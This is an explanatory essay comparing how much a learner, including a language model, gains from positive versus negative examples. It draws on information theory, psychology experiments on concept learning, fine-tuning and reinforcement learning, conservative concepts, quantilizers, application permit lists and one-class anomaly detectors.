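# Teaching a System by Positive or Negative Examples: Which Carries More Information, and When

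## What positive and negative examples are, and why the choice between them matters

A person or a machine can learn an unwritten rule from examples. A teacher presents some cases as acceptable, called positive examples, and others as unacceptable, called negative examples, and the learner works out what else fits the rule. Psychologists and learning theorists have long studied how much a learner can get from each kind. Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face a practical version of this question, because they have to decide whether to pay people to write good answers or to mark bad ones.

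Suppose a shop that sells kettles online wants a system to answer its customers' emails, and starts by giving it ten good replies from its best clerk. All ten are polite, mention the order number and run to fewer than a hundred words. They also all happen to offer a refund or a replacement. The system can use these replies as models for answering a customer with a broken kettle, but it can't tell which of their shared features matter. It doesn't know whether two hundred words would be too long, or whether every reply must offer a refund or a replacement. The clerk didn't have to refuse anyone in those ten emails, so they don't show what an acceptable refusal looks like, or whether the shop would accept one at all.

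Now suppose the shop starts again with ten bad replies. One promises a refund that the shop does not give, one invents a delivery date, one gives away another customer's address, and so on. If the clerk has noted the fault in each, the system has ten things to avoid. Without the notes, it is unclear why the clerk rejected each reply. The email with the invented date also rambled and misspelt the customer's name, and any of these faults might be the reason. Either way, the system still has no example of an acceptable reply, and avoiding all ten faults is not enough to produce one, since even a blank email would avoid them.

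### The basic terms

A positive example is an output or case that the teacher presents as acceptable or as belonging to the concept, and a negative example is one presented as unacceptable or as outside the concept. "Positive" does not always mean good. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) work on monitors that watch AI systems for misbehaviour. The concept there is misbehaviour, so the positive examples are examples of bad conduct.

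The acceptable region is the set of all outputs that the teacher would accept, including those that nobody has yet produced. It is usually a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, and it can have an awkward shape. The post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a hypothetical machine that assembles burritos atom by atom, and a commenter there calls the acceptable burritos "a really narrow and twisty target". For any good burrito in the training set, most of the arrangements of atoms that resemble it more than they resemble the others would be toxic. Acceptable emails can vary more, though one wrong digit in a refund makes a reply unacceptable.

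A hypothesis is a candidate rule for which outputs are acceptable, and a learner's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses it considers. For example, "any polite reply that mentions the order" and "any polite reply under a hundred words that offers money back or a new kettle" are both hypotheses that fit the clerk's ten good emails. An example teaches by eliminating the hypotheses it contradicts, so a single good reply that refuses a refund would eliminate the narrower rule.

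The usual unit for the amount learned is the bit. Learning one bit halves the total probability of the possibilities still open. If eight rules are equally likely, an example that rules out four supplies one bit, and an example that rules out all but one supplies three.

The base rate is the share of acceptable outputs among those the learner would produce or face in a test. For a model attempting tasks, it is usually called the pass rate. It depends heavily on where the outputs come from. Almost no random string of letters would make an acceptable email to a customer, but nine in ten drafts from a system that already writes decent English might. The shop's standards are the same in both cases, so acceptable outputs are "rare" only relative to a particular source.

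For a learner that has to act, a demonstration is a positive example that provides a complete piece of behaviour to imitate, such as the clerk's whole email. A rejection is a judgement that an output, often the learner's own, is unacceptable. A demonstration shows every word of one acceptable reply, whereas a rejection applies to the whole email and doesn't show where the fault is.

### Examples, verdicts and written rules

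Arguments about positive and negative teaching often confuse the examples a teacher supplies with the verdicts a teacher gives on the learner's own outputs. The teacher chooses which examples the learner sees, but the learner's habits determine which outputs the teacher can judge. If the system never drafts an answer to a warranty question, no verdict will ever concern warranties. Verdicts can also be positive or negative, so feedback on a learner's attempts is not the same as negative examples. "Yes, send that one" turns the learner's own draft into a positive example.

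A written rule, unlike an example, states the general point directly, so the learner does not have to infer it from cases. "Never give out another customer's address" covers every address, including those of future customers. AI companies write such rules at length. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, on matters ranging from conflicting instructions to tone. The Model Spec also contains examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for the Claude models, contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with the cultivation of good judgment.

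Rules also have gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, discusses a case similar to the kettle shop's. A business has instructed the model to handle customer service for one software product, and a user asks a general coding question. The instruction neither permits nor forbids an answer, so Anthropic had to add guidance that the model can typically help.

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that negative constraints are superior to preferences, meaning judgments about which of two responses is better. Cheng counts both written prohibitions ("do not generate malware") and penalties for wrong answers in mathematics as negative constraints. However, a prohibition states the general class of outputs to avoid, whereas a penalty marks only one answer as wrong. Preferences are used in preference tuning, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as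 giving a model pairs of its own answers and indicating which one people preferred. These comparisons differ from demonstrations because the preferred answer may only be the less bad of two poor ones. An argument against comparisons therefore does not automatically count against showing a learner good work.

### How language models learn from demonstrations and from verdicts

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. At this stage, it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more quiz questions, as the chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* illustrates. Supervised fine-tuning changes this with demonstrations. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, often from experts, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. For prompts x and responses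 y, training maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over all the pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after x. Developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as imitation of expert behaviour. The method has no natural place for a bad example, because training on a response makes the model more likely to produce it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that this happens even when a warning accompanies the response.

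Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. In the version most relevant here, a program checks each attempt and returns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the checker extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. For computer code, the checker runs the program on inputs whose correct outputs it already has. The model produces several answers to each of many questions, the algorithm shifts the model towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats with the same questions. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines the goal as maximising the expected reward over the model's own responses, which is the same as raising the average pass rate when rewards are 0 or 1. Nobody has to write example answers, but the model has to produce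 a correct answer before there is anything to reinforce.

Fine-tuning also gives the learner more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning does. It supplies a correction at every token of a demonstration, whereas reinforcement learning often supplies one number at the end of an attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel illustrates the difference in *bits per sample* with a model that has to continue the text "The sky is". Supervised training gives the model the answer, "blue". Under reinforcement learning, the model might try "halcyon", be told that it is wrong, try "serendipity", be told the same, and continue through the vocabulary.

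### Judging outputs and producing them

How much a learner needs from its examples depends on its task. The kettle shop might use a classifier to read every draft and block the unacceptable ones. That classifier needs to learn the whole boundary of the acceptable region, because a draft could fall on either side of it at any point. A generator that writes the replies needs to produce only one acceptable reply to each email, so it can stay well inside the region without learning where the boundary is. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the same point about programming, noting that a model that writes Python has to keep producing valid programs, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the language's complete grammar.

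Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turn this into a precise game. An opponent secretly picks a language (a set of strings) from a possibly infinite list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time. The learner sees only these positive examples and gets no feedback on its guesses. In the identification version, it must eventually settle on the correct language. In the generation version, it must reach a point after which it produces a new string from the language at every step. They prove that generation is possible for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas identification is impossible for some of these lists. However, their generator may achieve this by drawing on an ever narrower part of the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) grades a range of tasks between identification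 and generation by how much of the language the learner must cover.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that producing valid outputs is in some sense harder than judging them. They turn a language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, then test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's. So if the classifier mislabels 10% of the statements, about 20% or more of what the model produces will be wrong. The result assumes that possible errors vastly outnumber valid statements and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

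The two results are compatible because they apply to generators with different requirements. Kalai and colleagues consider a model meant to reproduce the full range of what people write, including birthdays and dissertation titles. They grant that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Similarly, the kettle shop could answer nearly any message acceptably with "Thank you for your message, a colleague will reply within a day." A generator that can fall back on such replies needs to learn little of the boundary, but it needs to learn more as its replies are required to be more varied and specific.

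### The two positions

One side holds that positive examples teach far more than negative ones because acceptable outputs are rare, so a positive example rules out more hypotheses. On this view, a teacher should spend most of their effort showing good work, and a learner that stays close to that work will seldom go badly wrong.

The other side holds that negative examples work better for teaching, because faults are specific enough for a teacher to name and check, while what makes an answer good depends on context and can't be fully described. Cheng would therefore teach safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency from what people reject, and reserve preference learning for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and tone.

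Whether positive or negative examples carry more information depends on four things. The first is how often the learner is already right before the teaching starts. A system whose drafts fail nineteen times in twenty can learn something different from a rejection than one whose drafts fail once in twenty. The second is how the examples were chosen. Ten replies that the clerk picked to show the shop's standards support stronger conclusions than ten pulled at random from the outbox and then graded. The third is whether positive examples alone can fix the boundary of what is acceptable, or whether the learner also needs examples from beyond it. The fourth is whether the examples, positive or negative, cover the situations the learner will meet in use, such as the first customer who writes to threaten a lawsuit.

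## The case for positive examples: when few outputs are acceptable, a yes rules out more than a no

Before a learner finds out whether a case is acceptable, it gives the case some probability p of being acceptable, which is the combined weight of all the hypotheses that include the case. A yes rules out every hypothesis that excludes the case, leaving a share p of the original weight. A no rules out every hypothesis that includes it, leaving a share 1 − p. Each halving of the weight counts as one bit of information, so a yes carries −log₂(p) bits and a no carries −log₂(1 − p) bits.

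| Probability that the case is acceptable | Bits from a yes | Bits from a no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.0145 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.64 |

If a learner knows that exactly ten of 1,000 possible outputs are acceptable, but not which ten, it starts with about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets and needs about 78 bits to identify the right one. One positive example leaves only the 1% of sets that contain it, so it supplies 6.6 bits. One negative example leaves the 99% of sets that do not contain it, so it supplies 0.0145 bits.

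A teacher would need about 370 different negatives to narrow the possibilities as much as one positive does. Dividing 6.6 by 0.0145 gives a higher figure, about 458, but each negative leaves fewer outputs that could be among the ten, so later negatives carry slightly more information than earlier ones. The teacher can identify the whole set with ten positives but would need all 990 negatives to do so without any positives.

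This comparison assumes that the teacher already has a good output to show. A learner guessing at random would find one only once in a hundred tries, and the verdict on each guess would carry only 0.08 bits on average. This is why the pass rate matters so much for models that learn from their own attempts.

### What the calculation does not give the learner

The bottom rows of the table mirror the top ones, so negative examples carry more information when most outputs are acceptable. If nine in ten of the kettle system's drafts are acceptable, rejecting one supplies 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 for approving one.

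p also depends on the case and on what the learner has already seen. After ten polite replies that offer a refund, the system assigns a high probability to an eleventh being acceptable, so that reply would teach it almost nothing. A good reply that refuses a refund would teach it far more, because the system assigns that reply a lower probability. A teacher can therefore waste positive examples even where acceptable outputs are extremely rare.

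In the example of the thousand outputs, a yes supplies 6.6 bits, but nearly all of them concern the output it labels, so the learner becomes hardly any better at judging outputs it hasn't seen. Once the learner knows that output 500 is acceptable, nine acceptable outputs remain among the other 999, and the probability that output 501 is acceptable falls from 1% to 0.9%. If output 500 had been unacceptable, that probability would have risen by a thousandth of a percentage point. If the learner did not know that there were ten acceptable outputs, and treated every possible set of acceptable outputs as equally likely, each output would have an even chance of being acceptable. A yes and a no would then carry one bit each, and neither would change the probability for any other output.

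Now suppose the learner knows that the ten acceptable outputs are next to one another in a numbered row. Such a run could start in only 991 places, so there are 991 hypotheses. If output 500 is acceptable, ten of them survive. The example still supplies about 6.6 bits, but now the probability that output 501 is acceptable rises to 90%, and the learner can rule out every output below 491 or above 509. If output 500 is unacceptable, 981 of the 991 hypotheses survive, so the learner has made almost no progress.

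The two versions carry almost the same amount of information and differ only in the hypothesis class. A learner can generalise from a few good examples only if it already assumes something about how acceptable outputs resemble one another. The kettle shop's system can learn from ten emails because it treats two replies that differ only in the order number as equally acceptable.

### "And" concepts and "or" concepts

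In 1952 the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland analysed how many positive and how many negative examples it takes to specify a concept. The numbers depend on whether the concept joins its features with "and" or "or".

In a pack of sixteen cards, each card is black or white, square or round, large or small, and plain or striped. The learner knows that the concept is a pair of features joined by "and", such as "black and square". There are 24 such concepts, and each covers four cards. If the teacher presents a large, plain, black square as a positive example, six concepts remain possible, which gives the learner two bits of information. If the teacher then presents a small, striped, black square as another positive example, only one concept remains, because black and square are the only features the two cards share.

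Negative examples can also identify the concept, but it takes at least five: two black round cards, two white squares and a white round card, with the sizes and patterns suitably varied. A single negative rules out only six of the 24 concepts.

The numbers are reversed for "or" concepts. "Black or square" covers twelve of the sixteen cards, leaving out only the white round ones. Two negatives that differ in both size and pattern are enough to identify the concept, whereas positives alone would take five. The kettle shop's standard is mostly an "and" concept, since a reply has to be polite, mention the order number, and keep other customers' addresses private. A standard that accepted any reply with at least one of these qualities would be easier to teach from negative examples.

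### What people do with equal amounts of information

How easily people learn from examples depends on more than the number of bits the examples carry. In 1953, Hovland and Weiss compared series of positive and negative examples that carried equal information, and people found it harder to learn a concept from a series made up entirely of negatives.

In *Concept identification strategies used for positive and negative instances* (1969), Denny and Benjafield traced much of the difficulty with negative examples to a single inference. They showed students rows of letters taken from A to H and asked which letters a row had to contain to belong to the concept. The answer was A, D, E and G. Everyone first saw a positive row with all eight letters. One group of fifteen then saw four more positive rows, each missing one letter that wasn't required. The other fifteen saw four negative rows, each missing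 one letter that was. Each row after the first was therefore enough to work out whether exactly one letter was required. At the end, the positive group classified an average of 7.3 of the eight letters correctly, and the negative group 2.7.

Most students in both groups assumed that a letter missing from a row was not part of the concept. This is correct for a positive row, which qualified without the letter, but wrong for these negative rows, which failed because the letter was missing. Seven students in the negative group had a median score of zero, so they had learned the rule almost exactly backwards. The four who drew the right inference from the negative rows all did well. Memory could not explain the gap, because earlier rows and the students' own notes stayed in view.

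The positive group had some luck as well. Strictly speaking, both series leave four letters undecided. The positive rows don't prove that A is required, because students never saw a row without an A. Students who scored eight had assumed that a letter present in every good row must be required, and the experimenters had chosen rows for which this was true.

When people get feedback on their own answers, however, hearing "wrong" can help them more than hearing "right". Earlier studies had suggested that "wrong" affects learners more, but learners in those studies also heard it more often, so they might have received more information. In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback*, Siegel and Downey (1970) made the two equally frequent and expected the difference to disappear. They had 40 students in two groups. One group heard "right" after correct answers and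 nothing after errors, while the other heard "wrong" after errors and nothing after correct answers. The students who heard only "wrong" did significantly better.

A likely reason is that people often test one rule at a time and look for another only when told they are wrong. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, call this habit pervasive in human learning. It would also explain why the effect seems to depend on the task. Ashby and O'Brien (2007), in *The effects of positive versus negative feedback on information-integration category learning*, point out that the studies favouring feedback on errors used categories that a simple, easily stated rule could separate. They tested categories that have no such rule and require people to combine several features. According to *Comparing the effects of positive and negative feedback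 in information-integration category learning* (2017), they found no difference between positive-only and negative-only feedback, and people needed both kinds to learn the categories when feedback did not follow every answer.

The preference for positives in Denny and Benjafield's experiment and the preference for negatives in Siegel and Downey's are compatible because the students had different tasks. Those in the first experiment had to work out a rule from cases someone else had chosen, while those in the second were correcting their own guesses.

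### Asking questions that should get a yes

People who choose their own test cases also tend to pick ones they expect to fit the rule. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and then propose other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "numbers increasing by two" will typically try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear yes each time. The hidden rule is "any increasing numbers", so these tests can never expose the mistake, but a single triple such as 2, 4, 7 would.

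Psychologists often cited this as evidence of confirmation bias. Navarro and Perfors build on a more favourable account by Klayman and Ha, who in 1987 called the habit a positive test strategy. People using it ask about cases that will get a yes if their current hypothesis is true. The answer may still be no, which would prove the hypothesis wrong. When the concept is rare and the hypothesis is about the right size, such questions are more likely to prove it wrong than questions about cases it excludes.

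Suppose 5% of the kettle system's possible drafts are acceptable. The system's working rule also accepts 5% of drafts, and four-fifths of those are acceptable. The rule then wrongly accepts 1% of all drafts and wrongly rejects another 1%. If the system asks the clerk about a draft that its rule accepts (a positive test), it has a one in five chance of finding an error. If it asks about a draft that its rule rejects, the chance is only one in 95, because the rule rejects far more drafts but makes the same number of mistakes among them. In general, if the concept and the hypothesis each cover a share p of cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to reveal an error. The same ratio applies when the clerk picks examples at random from the acceptable drafts and from the unacceptable ones. An acceptable draft has a one in five chance of contradicting the system's rule, and an unacceptable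 draft has a one in 95 chance.

Wason's task does not meet the assumption about size, because the learner's guess, "increasing by two", covers only a tiny part of the true rule, "increasing". Every positive test of the guess therefore also fits the true rule. This happens even though the true rule is sparse, since only one in six orderings of three different numbers is increasing. For positive tests to work, it is therefore not enough that the concept is rare, and the learner's guess must also not be far too narrow.

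Klayman and Ha's formal analysis dealt with a learner that has one hypothesis and wants to know whether it is wrong. Navarro and Perfors extended it to a learner that wants to find the true rule among many. They treat the problem as a game of twenty questions in which the learner tries to identify a hidden rule, such as "perfect squares", by asking whether particular numbers fit it. If a number fits 1% of the remaining rules, there is a 1% chance that the answer is yes, which eliminates 99% of them, and a 99% chance that it is no, which eliminates 1%. If the number fits half the rules, either answer eliminates half of them. The even split yields one bit of information, while the lopsided question yields an average of 0.08 bits. A learner that could survey every remaining rule should therefore keep splitting them evenly, and would have no reason to prefer questions to which it expects a yes.

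Few learners can do that, because people hold only a handful of rules in mind at once. When rules are sparse, a number chosen at random fits few of them, so the answer to most questions is likely to be no. Choosing a number that fits the rule in mind guarantees that at least that rule predicts a yes, which brings the question closer to an even split between yes and no. The learner doesn't need to know how sparse the rules are, and the argument still holds if the rules have some exceptions.

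The improvement can be modest, though. With 32 unrelated rules that each cover a tenth of the numbers, a number chosen at random fits about three rules, and one chosen by positive testing fits about four. The ideal number would fit sixteen, so that either answer eliminated half the rules. Navarro and Perfors call positive testing near-optimal only for a learner with this limited view. They expect its advantage to shrink as the learner eliminates rules, because a learner who can consider all the remaining rules at once can go back to splitting them in half.

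If people choose examples for the information they carry, rather than preferring positive ones regardless, they should switch to negatives when the concept covers most cases. Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) tested this with a sorting game in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*. Participants had to sort 64 drawings of plankton into those rich in a fictional substance and those poor in it. Each group was told that 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich, and participants could ask to see a labelled example of either kind.

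In every group, the most common approach was to ask for equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Among people with a preference, more favoured whichever kind was rarer, even when that meant asking for the plankton they were not looking for. Positives still made up slightly more than half of all requests, at 52%. The shift towards the rarer kind was statistically significant only in rounds where people scored highly, so it may reflect an understanding of the task rather than a general human habit.

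### Why useful categories tend to be small

The advantage of positive examples depends on concepts being sparse, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. For every category that contains three animals out of ten, there is another that contains the remaining seven. Navarro and Perfors observe that if all possible categories are equally plausible, they cover exactly half the domain on average. But many concepts people use are sparse. Most animals are not dogs, for example, and the rules people spontaneously come up with for numbers are also very sparse.

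Their explanation starts from an older idea in psychology, that members of a good category resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. They score a category by taking the average similarity between its members and subtracting the average similarity between members and non-members. A small category's score averages over fewer pairs, so it can more easily be extreme. If the category has m members out of M items and the similarities are random, the variance of its score is proportional to

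1/(m(m − 1)) + 1/(2m(M − m)).

With ten items, this gives 0.104 for a category of four and 0.054 for a category of six, so the best and worst categories both tend to be small. Among the digits, for example, 2, 4 and 6 form a good category, while the other seven form a mediocre one because it mixes five odd numbers with 0 and 8.

Real similarities are not random, so Navarro and Perfors also scored every possible category in data on how similar people find numbers, countries and family relationships. Small categories again came to dominate, but only as the minimum score for inclusion rose. Among the 32,768 possible categories of the fifteen family terms, those that scored above zero contained 7.58 terms on average, almost exactly half.

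If the members of a concept are alike, a positive example also gives information about similar cases. The outputs outside the concept are usually a mixed collection, so a negative example gives little information about the rest. For example, an email that gives away an address and an email that misstates a refund are both emails the shop wouldn't send, but they are otherwise unrelated.

### A test with a language model proposing the rules

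*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) studies the positive test strategy in a machine learner. The learner must find a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposes candidate rules as short programs. The learner discards any that conflict with the answers so far, weights the rest, and picks another number to ask about. When too few candidates survive, the model generates more.

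They compared three ways of picking the number. The first maximises expected information by choosing the number that most usefully divides the weighted candidates. The second, the positive test strategy, picks a number that fits the leading candidate. The third picks at random. The learner stopped when it was at least 95% confident in one rule or had asked 50 questions.

| Hidden rule | Numbers it covers (of 101) | Maximum information | Positive tests | Random |
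|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square numbers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiples of 4 | 26 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Odd numbers | 50 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Powers of 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 15 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 44 | 8 | not in 50 | 13 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 17 | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Digits sum to less than 8 | 37 | 43 | not in 50 | not in 50 |
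| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 11 | 31 | not in 50 | 41 |
| One less than a prime | 26 | not in 50 | not in 50 | not in 50 |
| Twice a square, minus 2 | 7 | not in 50 | not in 50 | not in 50 |

Positive tests did better than the information-maximising strategy on the four easiest rules and worse on the next four. All twelve rules cover less than half of the numbers, so positive testing can fail even when the rule is sparse. With "multiples of 3 or 7", the learner can make the same mistake as Wason's participants. If it settles on "multiples of 3", it will test only multiples of 3, get a yes every time, and never discover that 7, 14 and 28 also fit.

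Chari and Pattanaik attribute the early success of positive tests to the language model. In their view, the most informative questions produce awkward combinations of answers, for which the model tends to write invalid or overly specific programs, while positive tests lead it to propose sensible rules. This is hard to accept as an argument for positives in particular, because the random strategy, which doesn't favour them, matched or beat positive tests on all four easy rules. The paper also gives only one count for each rule and strategy, so gaps of two or three questions could be chance.

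The step-by-step record for "multiples of 4" shows which answers changed the learner's mind. Under positive tests, it first favoured "powers of 2" and asked about 1, which is a power of 2. The answer was no, and it switched immediately to the correct rule. Under the information-maximising strategy, it first favoured the correct rule, then asked about 64 and 32. Both numbers fit both rules, but the learner gives extra weight to narrower rules that contain all the positives, so it became certain of "powers of 2". It then asked about 22 and 77, which fit neither rule, and the two no answers did not change its mind. When it asked about 36, it expected another no but got a yes, which ruled out "powers of 2".

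## The case for staying close to known good examples

Positive examples may also be safer to learn from, regardless of how many bits they carry. No teacher could list every way an output can be harmful, but the teacher doesn't need to if the learner produces only outputs that closely resemble approved ones. The kettle shop may never have thought to forbid replies that recommend repairing a plugged-in kettle, but a system that writes only replies like the clerk's won't send one.

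### Simple rules, narrow rules and memorised lists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls a rule of this kind a conservative concept. It should be simple and accept as few cases as possible. In an example from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a learner has to work out which numbers belong to a hidden concept, given that 3, 5, 13 and 19 do and 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these examples.

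| Rule | Numbers it accepts | New numbers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | No limit | 7, 9, 21, −1 and so on |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also accepts 9⁹⁹⁹, which has little in common with 3 or 19 except being odd. The last rule only lists the examples, so a learner that followed it could never produce anything new. Yudkowsky wants something like the two rules in the middle.

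Penalising an ordinary classifier heavily for accepting bad cases wouldn't necessarily lead it to such a rule. A commenter on the article suggested a penalty a hundred times the usual size, but "all odd numbers" accepts none of the three numbers that got a no, so the penalty would never apply to it. Yudkowsky worries that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the teacher hasn't noticed, and a penalty for errors on those same examples can't resolve the ambiguity.

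His main illustration is the burrito problem. An AI that can build almost anything has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five things that aren't burritos. If none of the five negatives contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude it. If the teacher adds a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, the learner may still accept one poisoned with ricin. If the teacher adds ricin too, the learner may accept radioactive iodine. Each negative example removes only one danger, which the teacher has to think of first. The five good burritos contain none of these poisons, so a rule that accepts only burritos similar enough to them excludes all three, along with any poison that nobody has thought of. The rule still has to be broad enough to allow a burrito that isn't an atom-for-atom copy of one of the five.

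Yudkowsky would apply the same caution to how the AI makes the burrito. The AI would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build a machine to assemble a burrito from atoms. If the unusual method looked better for some other reason, the AI could point out the unusual step and ask a person to approve it.

### Permit lists and block lists

Computer security involves a similar choice. An organisation can keep a block list of programs that its computers must not run and allow all others, or a permit list of programs they may run and block all others. NIST, the US standards agency, describes permit lists as a way to stop employees from downloading programs that might contain malware. Its *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, by Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, gives detailed instructions. US security guidance reproduced in Truyo's *CM.L2-3.4.8* calls permit lists the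 stronger policy. They stop new malware from the first day because, unlike block lists, they don't require anyone to identify it first.

Permit lists take more work to maintain. CyberDefenders' *Application whitelisting* points out that someone has to approve everything that may run and update the list as the organisation's computers change. According to SecurityWeek, NIST expects large organisations with centrally managed computers to benefit most.

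The comparison supports the positive view only up to a point, because a permit list accepts only exact copies of what has been approved. Security software can identify an approved program by a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different code. This is practical because an office runs the same programs every day. The kettle shop could similarly approve a hundred form letters and send nothing else. A system that writes new replies can't use such a list, so it needs a way to decide which replies are similar enough to the approved ones.

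### A limit on how far to depart from the examples

Jessica Taylor suggests a way to measure this in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The learner first uses the good burritos to estimate a distribution b, the probability that the ordinary process behind the examples would make each possible burrito. The learner's equipment may not be able to make all of them, so the learner produces burritos from a second distribution, f.

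The obvious choice for f can be dangerous. It keeps only the burritos in b that the machine can make and scales up their probabilities until they add up to one. The kind of estimate Taylor has in mind gives every burrito some probability, however small. If the only burritos the machine can make contain dangerous nanobots, scaling up their probabilities guarantees that it makes one of them.

Taylor's measure detects this. It finds the burrito whose probability has grown by the largest factor and expresses that factor in bits:

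k = log₂ max f(x)/b(x)

where the maximum is over all burritos x. If the burritos that the machine can make account for an eighth of b, each becomes eight times likelier and k is 3. If they account for only a millionth of b, k is about 20. Taylor calls k the "bits of unnaturalness".

A low k limits the harm that f can do. Suppose that each burrito has a cost c(x), which is never negative. No burrito is more than 2ᵏ times likelier under f than under b, so

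Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ b(x)c(x).

The expected harm under f is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the expected harm under b. When k is 3, the factor is eight, so if one ordinary burrito in 10,000 makes someone ill, at most eight in 10,000 of the machine's will. The limit holds even if nobody knows which burritos are harmful or why, so the teacher doesn't need any negative examples.

The condition that costs are never negative matters because otherwise benefits could cancel out harms in the average. Suppose half of all ordinary burritos do £1 of good through their distant effects and the other half do £1 of harm, so their average cost is zero. If f contains only the harmful half, k is just 1, but the average cost rises to £1, which is more than twice zero. Taylor recognises this difficulty, because making even one burrito could conceivably change the course of history for better or worse.

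The same reasoning can limit a system that tries to do a task well. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a "quantilizer", which ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Each of those actions becomes 100 times more likely than if the system picked from all the actions, so the expected harm can be up to 100 times greater. The system does better than it would by picking from all the actions, without always taking the most extreme one. The hard part is finding a starting distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will usually accomplish the task.

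### Drawing the smallest region around the examples

Engineers already train detectors on good examples alone, using a method called one-class classification. A well-known version, support vector data description, turns each example into a point and looks for the smallest sphere that contains the points. It chooses a centre a and a radius R to minimise

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

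Here φ(xᵢ) is the point for example i, ξᵢ measures how far it lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for points outside. If the only feature is length and the clerk's replies are 60, 70, 80 and 95 words long, the smallest "sphere" is the range from 60 to 95. A fifth reply of 400 words would extend the range to 400 unless C were low enough to leave that reply outside. The detector accepts a new reply if its length falls within the range.

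Newer versions use a neural network that also learns the features. The network can then shrink the sphere as far as possible by mapping every input to the same point, which puts bad examples inside the sphere along with the good ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, prevent this collapse with help from a small set of labelled anomalies. Even a method built to learn from positives can therefore benefit from a few negatives.

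Factories use detectors trained on good examples to look for faulty products, since faults are rare and varied. Researchers often score these detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a faulty item as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing scores 50%. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a leading detector on two sets of product images. It scored 99.7% on the older set, MVTec AD, but only 63.4% on the newer MVTec AD 2, even though it had learned from good images of the new products. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newer set as a harder test, with transparent and overlapping objects, tiny defects, and products that vary widely even when they have no faults.

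Detectors are slowly improving on the harder images. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with the best entries in the previous year's competition on how accurately each marked the faulty parts of an image. Their detector's average F1 score, which reflects both missed faults and false alarms, was 57.4%, up from 53.8%. It scored 88% on fabric but only 12% on cans, and it tended to miss faults where something was absent, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or the contents of a vial.

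A similar approach can filter messages to a language model. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. They then set it to catch 95% of the offensive messages in the OffensEval collection. At that setting, one version wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts, while the best existing filter they tested flagged 52%.

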